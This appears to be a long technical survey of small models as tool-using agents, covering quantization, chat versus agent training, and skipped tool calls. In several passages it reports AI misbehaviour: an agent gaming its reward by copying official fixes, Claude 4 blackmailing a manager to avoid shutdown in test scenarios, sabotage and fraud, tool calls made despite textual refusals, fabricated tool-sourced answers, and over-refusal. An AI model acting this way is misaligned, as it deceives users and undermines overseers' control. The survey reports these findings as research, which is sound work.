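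Compression changed tool use more clearly, and in opposite directions for two models. At 16 bits, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 17 problems without running code and 10 after running it. With AWQ, it solved none without running code and 25 after running it. The instructions told the models always to test their code, so the compressed version followed them more closely. Devstral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, tried to use the tool in 42% of attempts at 16 bits but in 27% and 21% at 4 bits. Most of its calls were malformed even before compression.

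*Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, October 2026) tested how 8- and 4-bit models handle a tool that fails once and works on the next try. It used 20 order-processing tasks, two older models and five sets of instructions. On tasks that both the 8- and 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5 7B could complete when the tool didn't fail, the 4-bit version did 50 points better than the 8-bit version with one set of instructions and 35 points worse with another. Each comparison used ten tasks.

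For Llama 3.1 8B, the result also depended on the scoring. These four comparisons all use the same runs with the same instructions:

| Tasks and scoring | Advantage of 8-bit over 4-bit (points) |
|---|---|
| Each version on the tasks it could complete without a fault | −17.5 |
| Only the nine tasks that both could complete | 0 |
| All 20 tasks, with a zero for any task the version couldn't complete | +28.3 |
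| All 20 tasks, with strict rules for the output format | −15.0 |

The first comparison favours the 4-bit version because it faced the temporary failures on fewer tasks. It could complete only 10 tasks without a fault, compared with 19 for the 8-bit version. The third result reverses under the strict rules because the 8-bit version often submitted an expression such as `200.0 * 0.5` when the instructions asked for a number. The 8-bit version would therefore do better than the 4-bit version here with a harness that can evaluate the expression, and worse with one that can't.

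### What the four studies support together

The studies don't support blaming 4-bit weights for most of small models' weakness as agents. The largest harm Jang and colleagues found was an increase in an error that Gemma 4 31B already made in a fifth of its calls at 16 bits. Devstral's malformed calls and Llama-PLLuM's low scores at 8 bits also occurred without 4-bit compression.

The studies also don't show that 4-bit weights are harmless. Two were too small, or used tasks too hard, to rule out a moderate loss, and two had no 16-bit version to compare with. Compression changed how some models used tools, and neither size nor architecture predicted which ones. Two-bit weights were disastrous for all three models in Prejzner's test, so they are a poor choice for an agent. That test is also the only evidence for using 3-bit weights.

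A useful test for a particular model is to run the 8- and 4-bit versions on the same tasks, with the user's own instructions and harness, and count failed calls as well as completed tasks. Eight-bit weights are the cautious choice if they fit, but for a 27-billion-parameter model they take 13.5 GB more than 4-bit weights, and that memory could hold a longer context instead. The four studies don't show which use of the memory is better, because none of them isolated the effect of a smaller context window or a compressed cache.

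## What does chat training teach, and what does it leave out?

A model may still fail most of its long tasks after a user has repaired the template, chosen sensible weights and left enough memory for the context. Its training may be the cause, because chat training rewards one good reply, while an agent's task can take dozens of steps. Comparisons between related models only partly support this explanation. Versions trained for agent work do far better on long coding tasks than general versions, but their earlier training often differs too. Some behaviour learned purely in conversation also carries over to tool use.

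### One reply or a finished task

In the usual form of preference training, the developer trains a reward model on many comparisons between pairs of replies. The reward model gives any reply a score r, and the scores have to fit the comparisons according to this rule:

```
P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))
```

If reply A scores two points more than reply B, it should win about 88% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to write replies with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs of replies, with the same aim. Either way, the reward depends only on the prompt and the text of the reply, and the example ends with the reply.

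The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on an 80-billion-parameter coding model, describes a recent version of this step. For each request, a judging model compares every pair of candidate replies on points such as accuracy, usefulness and conversational style. The Qwen team reports that training on the ranked data made the model's style more consistent and its language clearer, and made it more likely to anticipate the user's next question.

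The same project also included agent training, in which the model works on a bug in a real codebase over many turns. The main reward depends on whether it completed the task. The two rules can be written side by side:

```
chat:   reward = r(prompt, reply)
agent:  reward = R(environment after the last action)
```

Suppose a user reports a failing date test and asks for a fix. A good chat reply explains the likely cause and prints a corrected function. A judge who can't run the project will prefer the clearest and most plausible explanation. In an agent loop, the same reply earns zero reward. It changes no files, and a simple harness ends the task because the reply contains no tool call.

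Developers can narrow the difference by testing the code in chat replies. The Qwen team had a separate agent play the user and try to run the proposed code, then discarded replies that didn't work. This makes the code in the replies more reliable, but the model being trained got no practice running code because the separate agent did that.

A single reward at the end of a long run doesn't identify which of a hundred steps helped. The Qwen team therefore added two penalties, one for runs that reached the turn limit without finishing and one for the exact tokens of a malformed tool call. During this training, the model's average run grew from 50 turns to 130.

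Rewarding the outcome can also teach bad habits. In later stages, the model learned to download the project's real history and copy the official fix. The team had to block commands that contained both a link to the project and a program for network access.

### What the chat reward can't strengthen

We can use the two rules to work out which skills chat training doesn't reward. A chat-tuned model may still have those skills from earlier training on terminal logs, bug reports and other text.

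The first missing skill is taking an action instead of describing it. A chat judge sees only text, so a good description of what to do can get the top score. An experiment in *Small agents should know what their tools do* found that text-only examples can even suppress tool calls. Stock refusals in public training data cut a small model's accuracy on one group of Berkeley leaderboard questions from 88.0% to 31.4%, and filtering out the refusals restored it to 84.8%.

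An agent also has to stop partway through its work and wait for a tool's result. Single-reply examples don't teach this, because the model writes everything after the prompt and no outside information arrives midway that could contradict its plan. A model trained only on such examples might make up a plausible result and continue.

*Davinci-Tool* (2026) offers indirect evidence that training on agent examples helps. It compares runs of the same tasks before and after fine-tuning on agent trajectories. After fine-tuning, the arguments in later calls on Berkeley leaderboard tasks depended more on the results of earlier ones, and the customer-service runs contained fewer tool errors. But the comparison covers only tasks that the model failed before fine-tuning and solved afterward, so it describes what successful runs look like and can't show how often models use earlier results in general.

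Constraints are easier to follow in a single reply because the prompt that contains them is usually close by. An agent may read "don't change the public interface" at the start and still have to respect it forty tool results later. Multi-turn chat training gives some practice at this, but the judge still scores a reply rather than the state of a project.

*ContractBench* (2026) tests whether agents keep to constraints they encounter during a task. All ten base models scored 0% on its 33 tasks, but base models have no chat template or tool-call format, so they failed before any constraint could matter. Their scores therefore don't establish that the skill comes from post-training, although *ContractBench* presents them as its cleanest evidence for this. *ContractBench* also found that later updates aimed at helpfulness sometimes made a model of the same size worse at keeping constraints, which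 is more relevant to chat training.

A model also can't practise checking its work in a single reply. A chat model can only advise the user to run the tests, whereas an agent can run them itself. An outcome reward should favour running them, because this lets the agent catch errors before its work is graded.

*Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent* (2026) measured how often models check while improving a program for a snake game over several rounds of a tournament. The models can read the results of earlier rounds. The table gives the share of each model's actions spent on two kinds of checking.

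| Model | Reading round results (%) | Testing locally (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B after further training | 21.5 | 11.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 31.8 | 7.0 |

The further training used examples that alternate written reasoning with actions, and the trained model also did much better in the tournament. But the model that hardly ever looked at its results was a coding model that had also had agent training, so chat training can't be the only cause. A likely explanation is that fixing a bug in one session gives little practice at reading the results of earlier rounds.

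The last skill is reporting the result honestly. A chat judge who sees only the text may prefer "I fixed the bug and all tests pass" to a truthful message that two tests still fail. Agent training doesn't automatically correct this. The rewards described in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* depend on whether the model finishes the task, the length of the run and the format of the calls, and none of them compares the final message with what happened. A model could therefore fix more bugs without describing its failures any more reliably, unless another part of its training rewards accurate reports.

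### Two versions of one base model

The cleanest test of these deductions would be to give one copy of a base model chat training and another copy agent training, then run both on the same tasks in the same harness. Published pairs come close, but none meets all of these conditions.

*Devstral* (Rozière, Neubig and colleagues, 2025) describes an early model trained for agentic coding. Mistral AI and All Hands AI, the company behind the OpenHands harness, trained the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small on trajectories from OpenHands, using the projects' unit tests to judge the final code. For the second stage of training, they kept only the trajectories that passed their strictest filters, and they finished with reinforcement learning. The resulting model solved 43.0% of SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt and 46.8% with up to three attempts.

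Devstral's developers didn't publish a score for Mistral Small itself, so we can't directly compare Devstral with its parent model. It's also slightly unclear which version the parent was, because the technical report names Mistral Small 3 and the model card, Mistral AI's *Devstral Small 1.0*, names version 3.1. In OpenHands, Devstral beat general models 10 and 28 times its size. That suggests that agent training can matter more than size, but Devstral had an advantage because it was also trained in OpenHands.

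*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) gives more recent scores for a general assistant, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, and a coding agent of the same size, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct. Averaged over the study's main benchmarks, the assistant scored 17.0% and the coding agent 29.4%.

The best-documented example of two models built from the same base is a larger pair. Qwen3-Coder-Next started from the pretrained base of Qwen3-Next, a general model. The Qwen team compared the two on code editing, knowledge and mathematics, but didn't publish a SWE-bench score for the general version, so the coding version's 70.6% has no baseline.

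*TrainExplorer* (2026) includes a third pair, built on a much smaller base, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, post-trained this base, and the paper compares the result with Qwen's official instruct model. One of the tests is Arena-Hard, in which a judging model compares chat replies.

| General version | Version trained for tools or code | Test | General (%) | Tools or code (%) |
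|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct | SWE-bench Verified | 6.7 | 51.6 |
| Same | Same | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6.7 | 13.9 |
| Same | Same | Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 19.9 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-Next | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 52.9 | 66.2 |
| Same | Same | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 80.9 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, official | Qwen3-4B, post-trained by Codex | Berkeley leaderboard | 84.0 | 93.5 |
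| Same | Same | Arena-Hard (chat) | 49.2 | 13.6 |

In the first row, two models of the same size from the same developer differ by 45 points at fixing bugs but by only 7 points on general terminal work. The coding agent's advantage is largest on the kind of task developers most often use for agent training. The harness can also limit the benefit of agent training. In the Qwen team's experiments, training on trajectories from one harness didn't transfer strongly to others.

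The Qwen3-4B rows show that skill at tool calls doesn't guarantee skill at chat. The version that Codex trained made better calls than the official model and wrote much worse replies. However, Codex may have trained a separate copy for each test, in which case the two scores belong to different models. Developers of general assistants now teach them to make tool calls too, as the official model's 84% reflects, but a model that does well at single calls can still have had little practice at long tasks.

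None of these pairs isolates the effect of post-training. *OpenThoughts-Agent* doesn't establish that its two models share a base. Qwen3-Coder-Next does share one with Qwen3-Next, but before post-training it was trained on trillions more tokens, including whole code repositories and agent trajectories. Its better code editing could come from that data, the agent rewards or both.

### The same fine-tuning on two different bases

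In *No Second Run*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the fine-tuning the same and changed the base model. They compared Qwen3-30B-A3B with their own 801-30B-A3B, which has the same architecture but was trained on agent trajectories late in pretraining. Both received the same 6.3 billion tokens of supervised examples and no reinforcement learning.

On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, the Qwen base scored 0% at the first three checkpoints and 8.8% by step 1,922. The other base scored 27.0% by step 30 and 43.4% at step 1,922. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, Qwen's finished reasoning model from the same family as its base, scored 7.0%. So the older Qwen base reached about the same low level with full commercial post-training as with light academic post-training.

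The final gap between the two bases was much smaller on the Berkeley leaderboard, which consists largely of short function-calling tasks, than on long software tasks, where they differed by a factor of five. The Qwen base started ahead on the leaderboard, at 40.0% to 31.3%, and finished slightly behind, at 46.3% to 48.7%.

These results are strong evidence that post-training isn't the only cause of the weakness. They don't prove that the agent trajectories in pretraining made the difference, because the two base models were pretrained on different data throughout. The team also designed the fine-tuning set and tested its own model. But the older base model remained weak after the same fine-tuning, so a developer can't turn every chat model into a good agent by adding a modest number of examples at the end of training.

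### Do values learned in chat carry over?

Training also affects which actions a model will take. Developers have long trained models to refuse harmful requests in conversation, but an agent with access to email or a database can do harm without being asked to write anything harmful. The best-documented test of whether this training carries over to tool use comes from Anthropic and covers Claude, a closed-weight model.

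*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional test scenarios. In one scenario, the model handles a company's email, learns that a manager is about to shut it down and finds evidence of his affair. In some runs, the model blackmailed him. Other scenarios give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

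The researchers considered whether some part of the training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was that almost all of Claude 4's alignment training had been ordinary chat without tools. In an unfamiliar setting, they argue, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about AI systems that turn on people. Two findings fit this account, though neither rules out other causes. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a different name, and further reinforcement learning improved the behaviour.

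They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured the average rate of misaligned actions across the three kinds of scenario.

| Added training data | Tokens (millions) | Misaligned actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Similar scenarios, with the right action | 30 | 15 |
| Similar scenarios, with the right action and better reasons | about 30 | about 3 |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 | about 1 |
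| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

The rate fell by only a third in the second row, which is surprising because the training scenarios closely resembled the test and every example showed the AI declining to do harm. To get the better responses in the next row, the researchers added instructions that encouraged the AI to weigh its obligations, then removed those instructions before training. In these responses, the AI took the same action as before but also explained it.

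Training on conversation can change what a model does with tools, as the last row shows. In these conversations, a person facing a dilemma asks for advice, and the AI has no tools and takes no action. Training on three million tokens of them matched the best result from scenarios that resembled the test, with about a twenty-eighth of the data. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour.

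The conversations that achieved this were unusual. They gave advice about moderately serious ethical problems, and Claude rewrote each answer to bring it closer to Anthropic's written principles for the model. Without that rewriting, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added data. The quality of the answers mattered far more than whether the examples contained tools, which may also explain why Claude 4's original chat training hadn't been enough.

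The researchers took existing chat examples with harmful requests, added descriptions of tools that were of no use for those requests, and made the system instructions longer and more varied. These changes reduced misalignment a little. The researchers call the reduction substantial in the post's introduction and "small but significant" in its results section. Because they changed the tools and the instructions together, we can't tell how much the tool descriptions contributed.

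This is limited evidence about weak agents, because Claude Sonnet 4 could already use tools competently and the training changed which actions it chose. A small model that describes a tool call instead of making one may lack a habit that ethical advice would not supply. The Anthropic study didn't include an equivalent experiment for diligence, in which a model learns from conversation why an assistant should check its work or admit a failure. Such an experiment would be informative.

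The work did not fully solve the problem in large models either. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud.

### Safe behaviour in open-weight models

The clearest warning for open-weight models comes from *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), which tested six models. Three were open-weight (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7), and all three are far too large for a home machine. Each model had mock tools for a regulated field such as medicine or finance, and received requests for data it shouldn't retrieve. In one run, a model replied that it had to follow data protection rules, but it also called the tools to look up and export the protected records.

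All six models at least sometimes refused in text but made a forbidden call in the same run. This happened in 219 runs even when the instructions told the models to verify that every action was authorized. Switching between the most cautious and the most permissive wording of the instructions changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 for the most sensitive.

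The scoring may make some of these cases look worse than they were. Cartagena and Teixeira graded only the model's last message, after the tool calls, so a model that fetched the records, recognized that they were sensitive and declined to reveal them counts as contradicting itself. That's still a failure, since the tool descriptions identified the data as sensitive, but it's different from refusing a request while carrying it out. The closed models showed the same mismatch, and the study can't attribute it to chat data because it compares finished models whose training is unknown.

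A method called Model Spec Midtraining has produced more encouraging results. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes it as teaching a model the content of its developer's written principles before the usual alignment training. According to BestHub's *New Paradigm for LLM Alignment*, a secondary summary, using both kinds of training reduced misaligned behaviour in Qwen3-32B from 54% to 7%. In another model, the rate was 68% at the start, 53% after only midtraining, 48% after only alignment training with written reasoning, and 5% after both. Qwen3-32B is small enough to run on a home machine, so the effect isn't confined to the largest models.

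*ClawSafety* (2026) cites a study by Plaut that found that safety training in agents persisted through later training for helpfulness, although the trade-off between safety and helpfulness differed between agent and chat settings.

The evidence on the smallest models concerns a more everyday kind of caution, asking before doing something irreversible. *Small agents should know what their tools do* trained models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters in a simulated office, where they learned to get the required confirmation from the user before deleting an event or sending an email. The researchers then moved them to an online shop with tools they had never seen, where the irreversible actions were placing orders, cancelling them and paying refunds.

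The models remained more sparing with tool calls, but lost much of the habit of asking before an irreversible action. They had apparently linked that habit to the names of the office tools rather than to irreversibility. Stating each tool's effects in its description changed this only a little. The examples in this experiment already contained tools and the correct behaviour, but that behaviour still transferred poorly from one set of tools to another.

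## Why do models answer without calling a tool they need?

A *skipped call* occurs when a task needs a tool and the model answers without making a valid call. In the most detailed test of this fault, models small enough for a home computer skipped the call on 12% to 29% of the tasks that needed one, compared with 12% to 19% for closed models. Experiments support two causes, stock refusals in the training examples and training that discourages needless calls. Overreliance on memory probably explains some skipped calls, but models also skip calls when their internal states suggest that they need help.

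### When is a call worth making?

A call takes time, lengthens the context and sometimes costs money, so a model shouldn't call a tool for everything. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, give a formal rule. Measured in points of accuracy, a call is worthwhile if:

```
P(correct with the tool) − P(correct from memory) > cost of the call
```

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time from memory and 95% of the time with a search, and each search carries a penalty equal to 5 points of accuracy. The model should search, because the 35-point gain is larger than the penalty.

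A model can't look up these probabilities. If it acts as though its memory were 92% reliable, searching appears to add only 3 points, less than the 5-point deduction for the search, so it answers directly. Its memory is still right only 60% of the time, so skipping the search loses 30 points on average, even after the deduction. With these numbers, the model skips the search whenever it treats its memory as more than 90% reliable.

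Too little confidence causes needless calls. If the model's memory is 93% reliable but the model behaves as though it were 70% reliable, it takes a 5-point penalty for a 2-point gain. This mistake does much less harm than overconfidence, provided the tool doesn't make the answer worse.

### How often do models skip a needed call?

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 questions about finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Each field has nine simulated tools. For 750 of the questions, the model needs a tool, and the tool's result deliberately contradicts the answer the model is likely to remember. For example, a stock-price tool might return $247.83 when the training data suggest about $180. The other 250 questions, such as how dollar-cost averaging works, need no tool. A rule-based program and two judging models labelled each answer by majority vote.

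| Model | Skipped a needed call (%) | Called but ignored the result (%) | Called needlessly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 (closed) | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.1 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19.1 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6 | 30.4 | 98.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.2 | 11.2 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
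| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5 | 5.1 | 0.0 |

Apart from the Llama models, almost every model that called the right tool also used the result, so the main weak point was the initial decision to call it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.6-27B differ by only about four points, little more than chance could produce with 750 questions. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen2.5-7B are clearly worse than the closed models. Newer models aren't always better, since Qwen2.5-32B skipped fewer calls than its successors of similar size.

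The models had explicit instructions to use the tools. The finance instructions, for example, require a tool call for any specific value and add "Do not answer from memory."

However, the skipped calls in these figures include more than answers from memory. The judges were also told to count refusals, calls to the wrong tool, and calls that the model wrote as ordinary text and the software never ran. Soni gives no separate figures for these. Llama-3.1-8B called a tool on almost every question that didn't need one, so it is unlikely to have answered from memory on a fifth of the questions that did need one. Many of its skipped calls were probably malformed or went to the wrong tool.

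Two small models, GLM-4-9B and Mistral 7B, made no valid calls, and Soni left them out of the ranking. Some of their answers gave a plausible value and named a tool as the source, although no tool had run. A user could easily miss this because the answer looks correct. Soni suspects that the parser contributed to Mistral's result but considers GLM's a clearer case of a model skipping the call. The parser may have affected GLM's result too, since another study found that the available parser didn't match GLM-4-9B's notation. In the database agent tested by Bozoğlan and colleagues, a GLM-4 model passed 17 of 30 runs in its best session.

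### Models that call a tool for everything

Llama-3.1-8B has the opposite fault. It called a tool on 98% of the questions that didn't require one. Size doesn't explain this, because Llama-3.1-70B did the same on 78% of them, while the similarly large Qwen2.5-72B never did.

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) had already reported this tendency in Llama models. Its test has 3,652 questions that require live information, a database or another specialized tool. The model has four possible replies: call a tool, ask for a missing detail, say that it can't answer, or answer directly. A direct answer is always wrong, because the model would have to invent it. When a question came with no tools, Llama 3.1 8B still chose a tool call 67% of the time, compared with 21% for Qwen2.5 7B. The Qwen models, however, seldom said that they couldn't answer, and either invented an answer or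 asked for more information.

Needless calls can also make answers worse. Zeng and colleagues gave models a Python tool for school mathematics problems that they could usually solve without it. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell from 89% to 39%, while Qwen3-8B's fell only from 99.2% to 97.6%. Qwen3-8B's drop may be partly an artefact, because the researchers used the same runs without tools to select the easy problems and to set the baseline.

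Yet Llama models don't always call tools too often. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested small models on 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator and 817 factual questions with a search tool. They counted a tool as necessary for a given model if that model got the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. The rates below are calculated from their published counts.

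| Model | Needed calls skipped, arithmetic (%) | Needless calls, arithmetic (%) | Needed calls skipped, facts (%) | Needless calls, facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 45 | 68 | 18 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70 | 15 | 60 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | 14 | 57 | 21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75 | 31 | 74 | 17 |

Here Llama-3.1-8B skipped 1,204 of the 1,623 calculator calls it needed and made few needless ones. Qwen3-8B called the calculator too often and the search tool too rarely, so a user can't assume that a model's habit with one tool will carry over to another. The questions, instructions and number of tools all differ from those in ToolFailBench, so it's unclear which difference reversed Llama's behaviour.

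These rates of skipped calls are much higher than Soni's, partly because the definition of need is strict. A model that is right nine times in ten without the calculator still counts as needing it, although skipping the call would usually do no harm.

### Why the database agent showed the opposite pattern

In ToolFailBench, skipped calls account for 96% of Qwen3.6-27B's failures on questions that needed a tool. But in the database tests by Bozoğlan and colleagues, runs without any tool call made up at most about a quarter of the failures.

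Much of this difference comes from the rules of the two tests. In ToolFailBench, the model gets one chance to call a tool, then must give its final answer with the tools turned off. In the other test, the database server returns an error message when it rejects a call, and the model can try again. A model that gets its first call wrong can therefore be classed as skipping the tool in ToolFailBench but as using it in the database test.

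The studies also differ in how they classify a tool call that the model writes in its answer text. Soni counts the call as skipped, while Bozoğlan and colleagues attribute the failure to the software that didn't recognize it.

The database tasks also give models more chances to fail later in a run, because each task takes several steps, while a ToolFailBench question usually takes one lookup and a few sentences. Database runs that used tools but never delivered a result made a median of two successful calls. Skipped calls are therefore likely to be the main failure when a user asks for a single fact, while other failures matter more in a long agent loop.

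### Do stronger models leave out more calls?

Naik and colleagues associated missing calls mainly with stronger models. Their GuardianAgentBench has 580 scenarios in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. Many of the missing calls are preliminary checks. For example, an agent might create a calendar event without first looking for conflicts. An agent that skips such a check may still have called other tools correctly.

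Their percentages are shares of each model's failures, so a model that rarely makes other mistakes will have a high share of missing calls even if it leaves out few. The last column below is a rough estimate of how often each model left out a call, calculated by multiplying that share by the percentage of scenarios in which the model's actions were wrong. All figures are for LlamaIndex, one of the three harnesses in the study.

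| Model | Overall score (%) | Missing calls as a share of failures (%) | Scenarios with a missing call, estimated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7 | 45.8 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.3 | 52.1 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 70.8 | 57.2 | 13 |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.8 | 39.6 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.1 | 55.4 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2 | 38.8 | 10 |

By this estimate, the stronger models don't leave out more calls than the weaker ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 leaves out calls about as often as Gemini 3 Pro, but it also makes more wrong and repeated calls. Even by share, gpt-oss-120b doesn't fit the pattern, because it has a low score but a high share of missing calls. It is also the only one of the six models that might fit on a large laptop, so the study offers little direct evidence about consumer-sized models.

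Naik and colleagues also tried to catch such errors while the agent was working. Before each tool call, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked the arguments and looked for irrelevant calls and required tools that the agent had skipped. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, these checks fixed 30 of 151 failed scenarios and broke 2 of 429 successful ones. The researchers tested the three checks together, so it is unknown how much the check for skipped tools contributed. The checks run only when the agent proposes a call, so they would miss a reply that contains no call.

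### Does the model misjudge what it knows?

The decision rule suggests that models skip calls because they overestimate how well they can answer from memory. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, examined this with 500 requests to describe people, places and other subjects that had come up in real chats. They ran each model with no search tool, with a required search, and with the choice of whether to search.

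Mistral Small 3.1, with 24 billion parameters, never searched when it had the choice. It scored 0.70 for factual accuracy, compared with 0.83 when it had to search. A parser that missed every call can't be the whole explanation, because the model called a calculator on 5% of hard arithmetic problems in the same setup. The larger gpt-oss-120b chose to search on 30% of the subjects and scored 0.72, compared with 0.76 when it had to search. If the cost of searching is left out, none of the seven models did better when choosing whether to search than when searching every time.

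The researchers also asked each model, without mentioning any tool, whether it knew the answer or needed help. If misplaced confidence were the only cause, a model that answered that it needed help would search. The answers of gpt-oss-120b largely matched its searches, but those of Llama 3.2 3B did not, so a model's answers about its own knowledge don't reliably predict whether it will call a tool.

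Zeng and colleagues found a similar mismatch in mathematics. They had Qwen3-8B try each problem 1,024 times without tools to estimate how well it knew the problem. With tools available, the model averaged 2.2 calls on problems it had solved more than 90% of the time, but often made none on problems it had solved less than 20% of the time. They suggest that the model wrongly believed it had already solved the hard problems. This is plausible, but the call counts alone can't confirm it.

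Cheng and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model needed a tool. They trained a second probe to predict whether it would call one. Both worked reasonably well, although need was harder to detect for factual questions than for arithmetic. In most cases where the model wrongly called or skipped a tool, the first probe correctly predicted whether it needed one. The researchers call this a gap between knowing and doing.

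They then used the need probe to decide whether the model would call a tool. If the probe predicted a need, the software forced the model to begin a tool call, and otherwise it blocked one. On new arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong decisions fell from 42% to 9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 38% to 15%. On factual questions, the rate fell by about a third for Qwen3-8B and just under half for Llama-3.1-8B.

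The models contain information that could improve their decisions, but "knowing" may be too strong a word for it. A probe trained on thousands of labelled examples can learn from the model's representation of a problem that long multiplications are harder than short additions. The model itself may never have learned to connect that difficulty to its own chance of error. This would explain why the probe did less well on factual questions, whose wording gives little sign of how hard they are.

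Better recognition of when a tool is needed doesn't guarantee better answers either, because a model may be unable to use the tool it needs. A similar controller built by Wu and colleagues raised Mistral's score on the descriptions from 0.70 to 0.79. On hard arithmetic, the same method made Mistral use the calculator more often but lowered its score from 0.51 to 0.43.

Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal why it skipped a call. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from the activations of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B whether the model would call a tool, before it wrote any reasoning. They then altered the activations to discourage calls. In the strongest version of this test, Qwen3-4B dropped its tool call in 49 of 100 *When2Call* cases. When altering the activations changed the decision, in either direction, the written reasoning often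 justified the new choice. In one example, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool set the volume. When the researchers encouraged a call, the model wrote a justification for setting the volume to 100.

### Training that makes a model reluctant to call

The strongest evidence that training data is a cause comes from learned refusals, such as "I cannot access files". In the experiment described earlier, stock refusals in the training data cut a small model's accuracy on some Berkeley leaderboard questions by more than half, and filtering them out restored most of it. This is better evidence than a comparison of finished models, because the experiment removed the suspected cause and measured the effect. It doesn't show that refusals are common in general. In *When2Call*, most of the models refused too seldom, even when no available tool could answer the question.

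Training against needless calls can go too far in the same way. Ross and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on examples where the right reply was a tool call, a question, or an admission that the model couldn't answer. They also tried preference training on pairs of right and wrong replies. The baseline models had only ordinary tool-call training.

| Model and training | Right kind of reply, *When2Call* (%) | Correct calls, Berkeley leaderboard (%) |
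|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, baseline | 47.8 | 57.9 |
| With *When2Call* examples | 67.8 | 51.7 |
| With *When2Call* preferences | 69.1 | 54.0 |
| 8 billion parameters, baseline | 49.1 | 62.2 |
| With *When2Call* examples | 68.2 | 57.5 |
| With *When2Call* preferences | 70.0 | 62.5 |

Imitating the examples improved the models' choice of reply but lowered each model's score by about five or six points on questions where it should have made a call. The researchers attribute this drop to excessive caution. Preference training avoided the drop in the larger model and reduced it in the smaller one. However, the preference data also contained a larger share of tool calls, including pairs of correct and faulty ones, which may explain part of the difference.

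Ross and colleagues add that the excess caution gets worse if training for helpfulness follows the fine-tuning, but they give no figures. This is worth measuring because many chat models go through these stages in that order.

Reinforcement learning can make a model call tools more or less often, depending on the reward. If only the final answer counts, a call carries no penalty, and under the decision rule even a tiny gain in accuracy justifies one. As expected, Zeng and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls per problem to 6.8 during this kind of training. They then continued the training with a small penalty for each call in a correct solution. In the final tests, the penalty reduced the average from 5.1 rounds to 1.7.

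They report no real loss of accuracy, and accuracy didn't fall on two of the three test sets. On the third, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination of 2024, it fell from 40.0% to 35.8%. That exam has only 30 problems, so the drop may be due to chance. The model may also have begun to skip some calls it needed, and a total count of calls doesn't show whether the skipped ones were needed.

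### Announcing a call and then stopping

Some models end their turn after writing that they will use a tool, without calling it. In *Model doesn't call tools*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user infinitebibliography describes asking a quantized model what a file named test.txt was about. The model replied "Sure, I will read the file" and stopped. In a simple harness, that ends the task and the user gets no answer.

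Chat training may explain the missing call. A short, polite acknowledgement is a normal way to end a turn in conversation, and a model with little agent training may not have learned to make the call after promising it. The user also noticed that the model did call tools in long conversations that already contained some calls, which suggests that it could produce the right format but needed earlier examples.

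The software could be responsible instead. The user reports that the same weights had worked well with Claude Code but failed in OpenCode and Open WebUI. A different template or set of instructions might explain the difference, and so might the compression. One forum post isn't enough evidence to tell. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same request in each harness, with and without an earlier tool call in the history, and inspecting the exact text it receives.

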